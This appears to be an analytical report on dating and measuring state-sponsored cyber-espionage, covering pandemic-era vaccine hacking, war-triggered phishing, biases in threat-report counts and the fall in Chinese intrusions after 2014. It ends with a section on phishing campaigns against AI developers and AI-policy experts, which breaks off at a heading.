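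At the end of March 2020, none of these six cases was public, though at least three of the actors had already started. Four were public by the end of July. The only case with an alleged instruction from an intelligence officer stayed secret for another five years.

### Russia's vaccine campaign

The APT29 campaign is probably the best-known case of spying on pandemic research, but it has no known start date. *Advisory* (2020), published on 16 July by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes attacks on organisations developing vaccines in Canada, the United States and Britain. The NCSC judged that APT29 was "almost certainly" part of the Russian intelligence services and that the hackers were highly likely to have wanted vaccine research. The American NSA agreed with the attribution, and Russia denied responsibility.

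The only timing the British summary gives for APT29's attacks on these organisations is "throughout 2020". Taken literally, this would put the first attack on 1 January, one day after Wuhan's announcement and before anyone had the virus's genome. But CSE, the Canadian signals intelligence agency that co-wrote the advisory, said that the hackers used certain techniques against organisations around the world "throughout 2020". That would be true even if they had first targeted a vaccine developer in May.

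The only earlier date comes from the Russian security company Kaspersky and concerns WellMess, one of two pieces of custom malware named in the advisory. In Global Security Mag's *NCSC report on APT group CozyBear* (2020), Kaspersky's David Emm said that from March his colleagues had seen more servers controlling WellMess, "indicating a potential new wave of activity". If those servers were for the vaccine campaign, preparations had begun between 61 and 91 days after Wuhan's announcement.

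There is little reason to assume that the added servers were for targeting vaccine research. The WellMess victims Kaspersky had documented were companies and government institutions in the Middle East and North Africa and an IT company in Europe, none of them a vaccine developer. Japan's computer emergency response team had described the malware in July 2018, so its operators had other work long before the pandemic, and they could have added servers to do more of it.

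Kaspersky didn't confirm the attribution to APT29 either. Emm said its researchers had found no overlap in code, infrastructure or methods with any known group. The British and Canadian agencies must have had other evidence. A New York Times article reprinted by Firstpost reports that a British agency monitoring international fibre-optic cables first detected the operation. With that access, the agency may well know when the attacks on vaccine developers began, but it hasn't published the date.

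The consulting firm PwC (2020) analysed a server that controlled WellMail and found a small amount of evidence that its operators were targeting COVID-19 research. This makes the campaign more certain but doesn't help to date it.

Healthcare was among APT29's usual targets, according to the NCSC. Even a precise date for the group's first targeting of vaccine research would therefore need to be compared with its activity against hospitals and drug companies in 2019. Russia clearly wanted vaccine research by July 2020, but the published record is consistent with that interest starting in either January or May.

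### Iran and North Korea

Iran's row is based on an attack on Gilead Sciences, the American maker of the antiviral drug remdesivir. In April 2020, hackers sent a fake email login page to a senior Gilead executive in legal and corporate affairs, according to Fox Business' *Iran-linked hackers targeted Gilead Sciences*, which carries Reuters' reporting from May. Reuters found an archived copy of the page on a website used to check suspicious links, but could not establish whether the executive had entered a password. The Times of Israel's *Israeli firm uncovers Iran-linked attempt to hack US virus drugmaker Gilead* reports that the method matched earlier attacks linked to Charming Kitten and that Iran's envoy to the United Nations denied any government involvement.

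Charming Kitten usually went after academics, so targeting a virologist could have been routine, but targeting a drug company's lawyer is harder to explain that way. An executive in that job would know more about licences and supply than about chemistry, so the hackers may have wanted information about licences and supply, though one email is weak evidence for this.

Iran may have started earlier. Dolev, the chief executive of ClearSky, the Israeli company that investigated the attack, said in The Media Line's *ClearSky CEO Explains How it Foiled Iranian Hack of Gilead* that his firm had noticed a change in the group's behaviour "in January or early February". He thought the hackers "might have" changed their methods and that somebody had asked them for information about the virus. If he was right, Iran's response lag was about five weeks or less. But he named no victim and gave no exact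 date, and he was describing his own company's success. His claim is a reason to look for Iranian attacks in January, but it isn't enough evidence for an entry in the table.

The evidence for North Korea has precise dates, but they fall late in 2020. Kaspersky (2020) attributed two break-ins with high confidence to Lazarus, a North Korean state group. The hackers breached a company developing a vaccine on 25 September and compromised two servers at a health ministry on 27 October. Lazarus also steals money, so it could have targeted the company for extortion, but the attack on the ministry makes it more likely that the hackers wanted pandemic information.

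The 269-day lag probably wasn't due to a lack of tools. Lazarus could apparently have made this attack months earlier, since Kaspersky found that the malware at the ministry infected machines in the same way as malware the group had already used against cryptocurrency businesses. North Korea may have waited until there were vaccine data worth stealing. It is also possible that Lazarus had been attacking drug companies since the spring and that none of them were Kaspersky customers. Kaspersky dated the breach using data from its own products, so it would have missed those attacks.

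### Did many states turn within weeks?

In September 2020 the New York Times reported that spy agencies around the world had responded to the pandemic with one of their fastest peacetime changes of mission in years. The article, which the NZ Herald reprinted, also claimed that every major spy service was trying to find out what the others were doing. The shift it described included American efforts to track foreign spies and protect laboratories, as well as the theft of research. No list of hacking victims could confirm or refute the account of that defensive work.

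The evidence from hacking dates for a quick turn to pandemic research is strongest for China. Two sets of hackers with alleged links to the Ministry of State Security had turned to that research, Li's by 25 January and Xu's by 19 February. Li may have been guessing at what would sell. Xu's case is stronger evidence about the state because, according to the Justice Department, an intelligence officer was asking for named researchers' mailboxes by 22 February. If the allegations are true, China's intelligence service made that request within 53 days of Wuhan's announcement and six weeks of the genome's publication.

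Vietnam may have retasked quickly. Its six-day lag is the most striking figure in the table but has the weakest evidence. If APT32 first emailed Wuhan's officials in January or early February, Vietnam did retask within weeks, but the date of that first email is still missing.

The first dated Iranian act came after three or four months, and the evidence for an earlier start depends on Dolev's recollection. There is no evidence that North Korea turned to pandemic research within weeks. Accounts of Russia's timing rely heavily on the phrase "throughout 2020", which does not give a start date.

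The public record supports a turn to pandemic research within weeks for one state, leaves the question open for three and shows no sign of a turn for the fifth. The timing of the reports probably contributed to the impression of a general rush. Those on Vietnam, Iran, Russia and China all came out between 22 April and 21 July 2020, so readers could easily have assumed that the four states had moved together. Google's count of a dozen government-backed groups, which was based on their use of pandemic-themed lures, would have added to that impression.

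The claim could still be true. Officials who spoke to journalists in 2020 may have known about cases that are still secret, as Xu's was for five years. But Namestnikova (2020), in *Kaspersky comment*, gave a different picture that December. Namestnikova, who led Kaspersky's research team in Russia, recalled that the only reports of vaccine spying in the first six months had come from Western intelligence agencies, about WellMess, and that several security companies had since noticed a growing interest. Her summary overlooks the Gilead attack, if drugs count as well as vaccines, and a Russian company had its own reasons to be cautious about accusing Russia. Still, it suggests that private companies were gradually able to see more of the spying over the year.

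### First contact and sustained effort

These lags all end at the first contact, which can take very little effort. APT32's hackers could have written their email in minutes, and Li's searches may have taken an afternoon. Neither would have required a state to move people or money from other subjects.

Sustained effort is a better sign than first contact that a government has changed its priorities, and it needs its own measure. An analyst could look for the first month in which a group attacked at least three organisations working on the new subject and then kept up that pace for two more months. Setting the threshold in advance matters more than its exact value. Few published cases contain enough dates to apply such a test, so analysts tend to use the first contact instead.

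Li doesn't come close to meeting it. He looked at three companies working on the pandemic between 25 January and 1 February. The next one in the indictment comes 101 days later, on 12 May, though the prosecutors' list may be incomplete.

Xu's alleged operation looks more serious. Three days after he reported that he was inside the university's network, the officer asked him for particular mailboxes, and he later confirmed that he had their contents. This is the closest the 2020 record comes to showing tasking directly. The three-day interval shows how quickly one officer could direct a hacker who already had access, but not how long the Shanghai bureau took to decide that it wanted the research.

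APT29 probably made the largest effort, though its start date is missing. It attacked organisations in three countries with its own malware. After the July advisory exposed the campaign, the hackers began using another tool to keep their access to existing WellMess victims, SecurityWeek reported a year later. By then the security company RiskIQ had found more than 30 active WellMess servers. Hackers don't usually work this hard to keep access they no longer want, but the servers don't show how many of the remaining victims were connected to vaccines.

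Ranking these states by effort could therefore give quite a different order from ranking them by speed. For example, Russia might have been the slowest of the first four to turn to pandemic research but put the most effort into it.

### European governments in 2022

A war is a more obvious trigger than an outbreak. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Four days later, TA416, a Chinese state-aligned group also called Mustang Panda and RedDelta, used a European diplomat's hijacked email account to write to officials of NATO countries about the invasion. CyberScoop's *Russian, Chinese, Belarusian hackers increasingly using Ukraine-themed lures in attacks, Google observes* reports that Google and Proofpoint both published on 7 March. The disclosure lag was therefore seven days, compared with more than three months in the APT32 case.

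The four-day response lag is misleading because the email of 28 February sent a new lure to people the group was already attacking. Proofpoint had watched the same group target European diplomats since August 2020. In November 2021 the hackers added hidden images to their emails that showed them who had opened a message. On 17 January 2022, 38 days before the invasion, they began a new wave with files named to suit each recipient.

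The hackers may have been responding to the Russian build-up instead. Cyber Daily's *Chinese-state-aligned hackers targeting European diplomatic offices* (2022) reports Proofpoint's finding that the tempo of TA416's work on Europe had risen sharply since Russian troops began massing on Ukraine's border. The build-up is a more plausible trigger than the invasion because it came before the increase. But troops gathered over months, so there is no single day from which to count how long any response took.

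Google's *An update on the threat landscape* described the same group's targeting of European organisations as "a shift" from the Southeast Asian victims Google regularly observed. Google's account alone would suggest that the group moved to a new continent within days of a war, whereas Proofpoint's describes an 18-month-old campaign that got busier. Proofpoint's version is more convincing on this point because its record is longer, and Google may not have seen the earlier emails. Like Google, Recorded Future describes a shift towards European governments, which it dates to the months after the invasion.

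Accounts of Proofpoint's findings also disagree about who worked on refugees and migration. In one version, it was the diplomat whose account TA416 hijacked, while in Cyber Daily's, it was the person who received the email. If the recipient had that job, TA416 may have been looking for information about refugees, but if the sender did, it mainly explains why the lure was believable.

The evidence of sustained effort is much better here than for any actor in the pandemic table. In a report from April 2026, Proofpoint describes frequent targeting of European governments that lasted until mid-2023, more than a year after the invasion. That duration is clearer evidence than any single email could be that China had become more interested in European diplomacy.

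TA416 turned back to Europe in mid-2025, immediately after the 25th EU–China summit, according to CyberScoop. The summit may not have been the trigger, because Proofpoint also mentioned disputes over trade, rare earths and the war in Ukraine. With so many possible triggers, one was bound to fall shortly before the emails. A state can also act before an event it knows is coming. Recorded Future found that the group had targeted the Vatican ahead of talks with the Chinese Communist Party in 2021. Measuring from the talks would give a negative lag, even though the targeting looks like a real response to them.

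### A one-day lag in 2026

The lag was even shorter after the American and Israeli strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026. Proofpoint's *Iran conflict drives heightened espionage activity against Middle East targets* (2026) describes a suspected Chinese group, UNK_InnerAmbush, that began emailing Middle Eastern governments and diplomats on 1 March. Its first emails offered pictures related to the death of Iran's leader, Ayatollah Khamenei. Proofpoint had too little history on the group to give it a permanent name, so outsiders can't tell whether these governments were new targets or the group's usual ones.

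The Belarus-aligned group TA473 responded more slowly but is a better example. Between 3 and 5 March it sent emails about the war to governments in Europe and the Middle East, and Proofpoint had never before seen it target Middle Eastern governments. A lag of three to five days is more informative when a group's earlier targeting is known. However, the only function Proofpoint could establish for the emails was probably to track who opened the attachment, much like APT32's email in 2020.

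The Iranian group Charming Kitten provides the opposite case. On 8 March it tried to steal a password from someone at an American think tank, using an invitation to discuss air defence in the Middle East. The hackers had started the conversation in February, before the first strike of the war, and Proofpoint read the attempt as a continuation of the group's usual spying. Without the earlier messages, the date and subject would have made the attempt look like a response to the war within eight days.

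These examples make it plausible that a state's hackers could have written to new targets six days after Wuhan's announcement. But every government knew on 28 February 2026 that a war had started. Wuhan announced only a few dozen cases of pneumonia on 31 December 2019, and a foreign intelligence service would first have had to decide that they mattered.

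## Deciding whether a rise in reported attacks is real

A response lag needs only one attack on a new subject. But a state may already have been attacking a sector for years, and then an analyst who wants to know whether its interest has grown has to compare counts. She might find two reported attacks on battery companies in one quarter and six in the next. Their number depends on two things:

reported attacks = real attacks × visibility

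The share of attacks that outsiders learn about can rise without any change in what the hackers do. A victim may buy better detection equipment, a security company may learn to recognise a group's new tools, or a government may start publishing what it used to keep secret. A low share doesn't distort a trend if it stays the same. If outsiders always learned of one attack in twenty, reports would double whenever attacks doubled. Comparisons become unreliable when the share changes between the two periods or differs between the sectors being compared.

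### Which victims security companies write about

Security companies publish free reports largely to advertise their services, so they have a reason to prefer writing about victims who resemble their customers. In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020) tested whether this leads companies to neglect civil society, such as activists, journalists and NGOs, who can rarely afford those services. They collected 700 public reports on targeted attacks from 2009 to 2018, 629 from security companies and 71 from independent research centres. A threat researcher at one company told them that an operation needs "something unique" about it to get into a public report.

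Only 82 of the companies' reports (13%) discussed an attack on civil society, and it was the main subject of 22. When the companies named the state behind such an attack, they named China, Russia or Iran 88% of the time. The independent centres attributed six campaigns to those three states and 11 to other governments, including Ethiopia and Mexico. They also reported 12 attacks on civil society in Africa, while the companies reported three there, all in Egypt.

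The 13% doesn't prove neglect by itself, because nobody knows what share of all attacks hit civil society. The independent centres can't supply the true figure, since they go looking for exactly these attacks, as Maschmeyer and colleagues acknowledge. (Deibert directs one of the centres, Citizen Lab.)

Looking at a single threat group avoids part of this problem. Companies wrote 57 reports on APT28, a Russian military intelligence group, and 15 of them, about a quarter, mentioned civil society. The security company SecureWorks found that 36% of the targets of one APT28 phishing campaign in 2016 were in civil society, and Citizen Lab found 21% in another. The share of reports mentioning civil society is therefore within the range we would expect if each report had described one target picked at random. The better evidence that companies neglected civil society is that only two of the 57 reports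 gave it priority.

Five commercial reports discussed Tropic Trooper, a group with suspected links to China, and none mentioned its attacks on Tibetan activists. One of them, by Trend Micro, listed a web domain with "tibetnews" in its name among the technical traces, but described the group as focusing on government, healthcare, transport and high-tech industries. An analyst who recorded only that description would have left out the Tibetan targets, even though the report contained evidence of them.

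This kind of selection can also create a false trend. Citizen Lab described a cheap, clumsy phishing campaign against Tibetans that began around January 2016, and no company wrote about it. Six months after Citizen Lab's report, Recorded Future reported on the same attackers, who had by then become more sophisticated. In a count of commercial reports, their attacks would seem to begin only after their methods had improved.

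### What ten years of reports can show

A bigger dataset built from the same kind of reports has the same bias. Yuldoshkhujaev, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *A Decade-long Landscape of Advanced Persistent Threats*, gathered 1,509 reports on threat groups from 2014 to 2023 and used a language model to extract the victims, attackers and methods. Government and defence was the most common target, averaging 65.6 incidents a year, compared with 48.5 for business. Throughout the decade, attackers usually got in through deceptive emails and malicious documents.

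The study is less reliable on trends. It drew on three public collections, which overlap, and the number of reports in each changed in different ways:

| Year | Largest collection | Second collection | Malpedia's collection | After removing duplicates and trend reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 171 | 104 | 13 | 168 |
| 2020 | 226 | 10 | 105 | 207 |
| 2022 | 51 | 77 | 117 | 136 |
| 2023 | 21 | 42 | 68 | 74 |

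Between 2020 and 2022, the largest collection shrank by more than three quarters while the other two grew. Attacks can't have both fallen and risen, so much of the change must come from how people maintained the collections. Yuldoshkhujaev and colleagues describe "a steady decline in APT activity since 2021", but they acknowledge in their limitations section that recent public reports appear less comprehensive. Less comprehensive reporting better explains at least part of the fall. The number of news articles they found about APT attacks rose from 21 in 2020 to 35 in 2023.

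For 2020, the team reports a noticeable rise in attacks on healthcare, to 14 cases, or 4.3% of the targets recorded that year. QiAnXin's figure for the same year was 23.7%. The two figures use different categories and units, but a fivefold gap mostly reflects how much the result depends on who is observing the attacks. A count of 14 would also vary by about four in either direction through chance alone. When the team checked about 120 reports by hand, 18% of the target sectors the model had extracted were wrong, and it had missed 11% of the real ones.

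The dataset is of little use for measuring how fast states retask. It dates an attack by the year it ended or, if that is unknown, by the year of the report. Only 235 of the 1,509 reports gave dates good enough to work out how long a campaign lasted.

The study also found that attacks often coincided with elections, wars and the pandemic, and inferred that hackers had scouted their targets in advance and were waiting for the right moment. Its evidence was 177 articles from a Google News search. Journalists are more likely to write about a hack when it touches on an election or a war, so articles about hacks would often mention such events even if hackers did not time their attacks to coincide with them.

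Analysts can use such a dataset to learn that a group has attacked a certain kind of victim before, which helps to distinguish a standing interest from a new one, but not to conclude that a group has never done so. Paying for private reports wouldn't solve this problem. *Kitten or Panda?* (2025), a study of public databases on threat groups, notes that commercial feeds are often limited to one provider's data, which restricts their coverage.

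### How a warning uncovers older attacks

In December 2024, US officials had counted eight US telecoms companies breached by Chinese hackers in the Salt Typhoon campaign. The government then gave companies guidance on how to hunt for the hackers in their networks. *Chinese hacking campaign hit a 9th U.S. telecom firm, White House says* (Tucker, 2024) reports that a ninth victim was found afterwards. Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser, confirmed that the guidance led to the discovery: "From that, yes, a ninth company was identified" (The Record, *US adds 9th telecom company to list of known Salt Typhoon targets*).

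The total could have risen from eight to nine without the hackers attacking anyone new. After an official warning, companies in the sector it names know what to search for, and their managers have a reason to pay for it. Victims may also be more willing to come forward because others already have. A sector that the warning doesn't name gets much less of this attention, so its count stays lower even if hackers attack it just as often.

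Britain's July 2020 advisory may have had a similar effect on reports of vaccine spying later that year, because security companies learned from it which malware to look for.

Governments sometimes issue warnings because attacks really are increasing, so a rise after a warning isn't necessarily an effect of the warning. Sorting the newly found attacks by start date rather than discovery date helps show the cause. If most began before the warning, the rise more likely comes from defenders searching harder because of it.

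### Two attacks a quarter, then six

Suppose that security companies have reported an average of two attacks a quarter on Sudland's battery companies, and then report six. If attacks occur independently of one another at a steady average rate, the number in each quarter follows a Poisson distribution:

chance of exactly k attacks = e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

Here m is the average, and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. With an average of two, the chance of six or more in a quarter is 1.7% for a single sector. An analyst who watches ten such sectors has about a 15% chance of seeing at least one count that high in any quarter, and a 49% chance within a year. If she picks out the battery sector only after seeing its count, the 1.7% figure overstates the evidence that something has changed.

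The formula also assumes that attacks are reported one at a time, but a single report often names several victims. If every report named two victims, and an average of one report a quarter produced the same average of two attacks, the chance of six or more attacks in a quarter would be 8%. With ten sectors, the chance of at least one alarm in a quarter would be 57%.

Now suppose that real attacks on battery companies have doubled, so that the average is four. The chance of six or more is 21%. If attacks have stayed level and visibility has doubled, the average is also four and the chance is also 21%. Say that a government warning about batteries has just come out, and the analyst therefore thinks a jump in visibility twice as likely as a jump in attacks:

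| Explanation | Probability beforehand | Chance of six or more | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 70% | 1.7% | 15% |
| Real attacks doubled | 10% | 21% | 28% |
| Visibility doubled | 20% | 21% | 57% |

She can be fairly confident that something changed. But before she saw the count, a doubling in visibility was twice as likely as a doubling in real attacks. It still is, because the count is equally likely under either explanation (a likelihood ratio of 1).

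Waiting for more data would help her tell whether the rate of reported attacks had changed, but not whether the attacks themselves or only their visibility had increased. Over a full year, she would expect eight reported attacks if nothing had changed, and the chance of 15 or more would again be 1.7%. If the average had doubled for either reason, she would see 15 or more 63% of the time, compared with a 21% chance of reaching the equivalent threshold in a single quarter.

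### Separating more attacks from better detection

To separate them, she needs data in which attacks and visibility would have different effects. One option is a fixed set of sensors, meaning the same organisations with the same equipment and the same detection rules in both periods. She can also look at comparison sectors, divide attacks by the number of organisations monitored, or search old logs again with today's knowledge. Each explanation predicts a different combination of results:

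| What changed | Fixed sensors | Comparison sectors | Attacks per monitored organisation | Old logs searched again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More attacks on batteries | Rise | Flat | Rise | Few extra attacks |
| More battery companies monitored | Flat | Flat | Flat | Few extra attacks |
| A warning about batteries | Flat | Flat | Rise | Many extra attacks |
| Better detection in every sector | Flat | Rise | Rise | Many extra attacks |

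If a security company protected 50 battery companies when it reported two attacks and 150 when it reported six, the rate was 4% both times. Percentage increases in reported attacks, such as those CrowdStrike published in 2026, are hard to interpret without the number of customers the security company was watching in each period. Even with that number, the comparison can be misleading if new customers sign up because they suspect a break-in.

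Comparison sectors are useful for detecting a general improvement in detection, but not the effect of a warning about batteries, because the warning doesn't affect the other sectors. They work best when they resemble the battery sector. Makers of electric motors would be a better comparison than hospitals, provided that Norland's hackers haven't become interested in motors too.

After a warning, searching old logs is probably the best way to test whether attacks have increased. Suppose companies search last year's logs for the signs the warning described and find two more attacks for each quarter. The earlier average was then four, not two, and a quarter with six is unremarkable. If they find nothing new, a real increase is more likely. But companies delete logs, and hackers change their tools, so an empty search isn't conclusive. An analyst should ask how many of the companies still had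 last year's logs before interpreting the result.

If the fixed sensors cover only a third of the sector, the analyst would normally expect them to record less than one attack a quarter. With counts this small, she may have to combine several tests.

### The fall in Chinese break-ins after 2014

The same problem arises when reported attacks fall. On 25 September 2015, President Obama and President Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (June 2016) examined 72 groups that the company suspected were based in China or served Chinese interests. It counted 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and May 2016, 182 of them in the United States, and found that activity had been falling since mid-2014.

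Published accounts of FireEye's chart give different figures for the fall:

- MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016) has just over 70 a month in September 2013 and 10 by the start of September 2015.
- FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) has more than 70 in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016.
- The Cipher Brief, a national security website, has more than 60 operations in 2013, just over 30 by early 2015, and about two dozen falling to a handful after the agreement.

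According to figures from MIT Technology Review and The Cipher Brief, most of the fall came before the agreement. But the chart counts break-ins that were active in each month, and some press accounts treat these as new ones. Sixteen months at 60 would add up to 960, far more than the 262 break-ins in the whole period, so FireEye must have counted many of them in several months. Ten new break-ins a month would produce a monthly count of 60 if each lasted six months but only 10 if each lasted one, so part of the fall could come from victims removing hackers sooner.

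FireEye's visibility may also have changed. Its data came from its own customers and investigations, and it didn't say how many organisations it was watching each month, so nobody can work out a rate. Mandiant, which FireEye later bought, had published its APT1 report in February 2013, just as the count begins. The publicity could have brought in victims of Chinese hacking and inflated the early figures. The latest figures are probably too low, because companies often take months to find an intruder and FireEye published only weeks after its data ended, but this delay can't explain a fall that had begun two years earlier.

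Break-ins probably did decline. According to MIT Technology Review, the directors of the NSA and the CIA both said in 2016 that Chinese hacking was down or that they were uncovering less of it, and their agencies didn't depend on FireEye's customers for information. FireEye also had a commercial interest in finding more attacks. When it announced in August 2016 that it would lay off about a tenth of its staff, executives blamed the downturn in Chinese activity.

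### Agreement, reform or concealment

The agreement can't have started a decline that began more than a year earlier, though it may have helped to keep the numbers down. American pressure in general is a more plausible cause. In May 2014, just before the decline, US prosecutors indicted five officers of Unit 61398. An opinion article in The Christian Science Monitor, *Chinese cyberespionage is down. That's a win for Obama's diplomacy*, argued for this explanation and cited a second steep drop in July 2015, after the US government had prepared to use sanctions.

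Reform inside China fits the dates about as well. Xi had begun a campaign against corruption by early 2013, and by January 2015 investigators were investigating 16 senior military officers. Some army hackers may have been selling their services on the side. The American indictment alleges that a state-owned company hired Unit 61398 to build a secret database of corporate intelligence. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told MIT Technology Review that China was keeping to the agreement because it was trying to modernise the army and reduce corruption. The army's main reorganisation came only on 31 December 2015, too late to explain why the count fell, though it could explain why it stayed low. If Lewis is right, many of the earlier break-ins never reflected a national intelligence requirement, so their end doesn't mean that Beijing had lost interest in the targets.

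Others thought the hackers had only become harder to detect. The Hill's *China's anti-hacking pledge put to the test* reported experts' view that Chinese hacking hadn't decreased. A Council on Foreign Relations commentary accepted that hacking had declined but warned that Chinese hackers might be becoming stealthier. Some groups did change their methods. FireEye described one that replaced many of its tools after a report exposed a favourite in late 2014.

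For concealment to explain most of the fall, however, dozens of groups would have had to get better at hiding at about the same time, and FireEye found no coordinated change in how they worked. One group used the same tools and servers to break into chemical companies from mid-2014 to June 2016, and FireEye could still see it. Some groups were also still active in other countries. Reuters (2016) quoted a Kaspersky researcher who said that the group known as Mirage or APT15 seemed to have stopped attacking the US energy sector and moved on to governments and diplomats in Russia and former Soviet republics. FireEye described another group that had apparently stopped attacking organisations in the United States but was still breaking into others in Taiwan, India and Japan. These shifts fit a change of orders better than concealment, which would have made the groups harder to see everywhere.

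By 2018, investigators had had more time to find what they had missed. McClatchy (2018) quoted a FireEye analyst who had seen groups re-emerge after they "appeared to have gone dormant for a while". That July, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Foreign Economic Espionage in Cyberspace* (2018) concluded that China was still stealing from American companies, but "at lower volumes" than before the agreement, according to the news story *Chinese theft continues in cyberspace as new threats emerge* (2018). In November, senior NSA official Rob Joyce said China was violating the agreement but the number of attacks had dropped dramatically, according to Reuters' *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?*.

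A 2018 study by ASPI, the Australian think tank, was more critical, finding that China was clearly or probably in breach of its agreements with the United States, Australia and Germany. The Council on Foreign Relations summarised the evidence that much of the work had moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security and become more targeted. According to SC Media, ASPI also warned that better methods could lead people to underestimate how much hacking continued. But *Careful what you wish for*, an article on ASPI's own website, The Strategist, found fairly limited evidence of intrusions that obviously broke the American agreement. The disagreement is partly about that agreement's terms, which ban theft for commercial advantage but not spying for national security. Navigation technology, for example, is useful for both, and counting break-ins doesn't show which purpose the hackers had.

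The most likely explanation is that Chinese groups did break into fewer American organisations, that American pressure and Xi's reforms both contributed to the fall, and that better concealment made it look larger than it was. Nobody has separated the effects of pressure and reform, because both built up over the same two years.

The fall in break-ins also doesn't show that China wanted less information. FireEye described a group that broke into an American software company in December 2012, returned in 2014 to package data on navigation projects, and came back in early 2016 to look at files on the same project. The monthly count fell by more than four fifths over those years, but someone apparently still wanted information about that project.

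## What the record shows about state targeting of AI developers

FireEye based its chart on 262 break-ins. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for AI developers, the companies and laboratories that train advanced AI models. As of December 2026, the public evidence consists of a few phishing campaigns, some general statistics about technology companies, and many accusations that Chinese companies have copied American models. Much of it concerns people and organisations close to the developers rather than the developers themselves.

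The most valuable thing a state could get from an AI developer is probably a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Training methods and plans for the next model would also be useful. But a state that wants to know how Washington will regulate AI would learn more from a think tank's email than from an AI developer.

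| Evidence | What somebody observed | What they inferred | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, May 2024 | Malicious emails to fewer than ten people connected to one US AI organisation | Chinese hackers wanted private information about generative AI | The hackers didn't work for a state |
| Phishing, February and July 2026 | Fake invitations to US experts on AI policy | China wanted to understand US policy on AI | Routine spying on US policy in general |
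| Intrusions at technology companies, April 2025 to March 2026 | Chinese groups' large share of state-sponsored intrusions | China wanted AI capabilities | The hackers wanted access to the companies' customers |
| Targeting of AI research, April to June 2026 | Spies and extortion gangs going after AI research and models | Chinese groups wanted to help Chinese AI | Money, or an interest in medical or military research |
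| Copying through public interfaces, since late 2024 | Millions of requests from Chinese companies to US models | The Chinese government probably knew | The companies acted for their own profit |
| Theft by a Google engineer, 2022 to 2023 | Confidential files in his personal account | He meant to benefit the Chinese government | He mainly wanted to start a company |
| North Korean job fraud | Remote workers with false identities | The regime wanted their wages | It also wanted what they could read |

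### Fewer than ten people in May 2024

The clearest known attempt on an AI developer is more than two years old. Proofpoint's *Security Brief* (2024) describes a May 2024 email campaign against fewer than ten people, all apparently with direct ties to a single leading American AI organisation. The sender mentioned an AI tool, expressed interest in reaching "technical personnel" and attached an archive called "some problems". Opening its contents installed SugarGh0st, a program that can record keystrokes and send stolen data to the hackers.

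Proofpoint didn't name the organisation, but it was probably OpenAI. ITPro's *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials* (2026) lists OpenAI employees among the people targeted. OpenAI said in October 2024 that its security controls had kept the emails out of employees' work inboxes.

The choice of recipients is strong evidence that the hackers wanted something from this organisation, because a sender who picked people at random would almost never hit several connected to the same AI developer. The evidence that they worked for China is weaker. Cisco Talos, which first described SugarGh0st, suggested that its operators used Chinese. Proofpoint found similar traces of the language in earlier campaigns but had no other evidence to strengthen the attribution. Chinese-speaking criminals could have left the same traces.

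AI may have been a new target for the group, which Proofpoint calls UNK_SweetSpecter. Its earlier targets included an American telecoms company, an international media organisation and a government body in South Asia. But Proofpoint had seen only a handful of its campaigns since November 2023, too few to establish what it normally targeted.

Proofpoint also pointed to the timing. On 8 May 2024, Reuters reported that the US government was taking further steps to limit Chinese access to generative AI. Proofpoint thought Chinese hackers might target people with access to the technology if such limits took effect. Its own list of technical indicators weakens the argument, because it first saw the malicious archive and the domain used to control the malware on the same day as the Reuters story. If the hackers were responding to that story, they would have had to find the right people, write a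 lure and set up a server within hours.

The longer-running dispute over chip exports is a more plausible motive. The United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so Chinese officials had reason to want American AI secrets well before that story appeared. But if those restrictions were the trigger, the response lag is 19 months, and an analyst could find several other triggers in between. The emails show that somebody was interested in an AI developer by May 2024, but not when that interest began.

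### Policy experts, with Anthropic as the lure

The next well-documented campaign with an AI theme had different targets: American experts on AI policy. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that TA419, a Chinese-aligned group, tried to steal their passwords.

Help Net Security's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (2026) reports that in February the hackers posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked an analyst at an American think tank to comment on the military use of Claude, Anthropic's model. From 8 July they posed as Lynne Parker, a former White House science official, and then as Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist. The first emails contained no malicious link. Anyone who replied to the July invitations got a link to a fake file-sharing page, which relayed the victim's password and one-time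 code to Microsoft and was designed to capture the cookie that keeps a user logged in.

The attackers in this campaign used Anthropic as a lure to target the think tank. An analyst who searched the coverage for the names of AI developers could easily list Anthropic as a victim by mistake, as with the WHO in 2020.

According to Reuters' *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts*, the hackers approached fewer than ten people at a handful of organisations, including experts on AI regulation, export controls and national AI strategy. Proofpoint read this as "an intelligence interest in U.S. policymaking rather than technology theft alone". That inference is good because such people know a lot about what Washington might do but usually little about how to train a model.

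It is less clear that anyone had given TA419 a new order. The group had been phishing people at American and Japanese think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms since at least April 2025. Mark Kelly, a Proofpoint analyst, told ITPro that the AI targeting was "an extension of that remit rather than a departure from it". Another Chinese group, TA415, also changed its targets in 2025, during tension over trade and foreign policy. Proofpoint's researchers, quoted by SecurityBrief, thought such changes suggest "evolving tasking requirements" but warned that the causes are often opaque. TA419's old assignment may simply have been to follow American policy, which by 2026 included a lot of AI policy.

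Reuters reports that Proofpoint linked TA419 to China through its malware, infrastructure and choice of targets. Relying on the choice of targets makes that part of the attribution circular. The Chinese embassy in Washington didn't immediately answer Reuters' request for comment, and Beijing has long denied carrying out cyber-espionage. This general denial is weak evidence, as Vietnam's was in 2020.

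Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China's Nation-State Hacking Operations* (2026) misdates this campaign against AI policy specialists, describing it as "running since at least April 2025". TA419's first known phishing of any kind dates from that month, but its first dated email about AI came in February 2026. An analyst who relied on the article would put China's interest in these experts about ten months too early. The article also gives the aim as learning about AI development, whereas Proofpoint had written about policy and regulation.

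### How 58% and 47% can both be right

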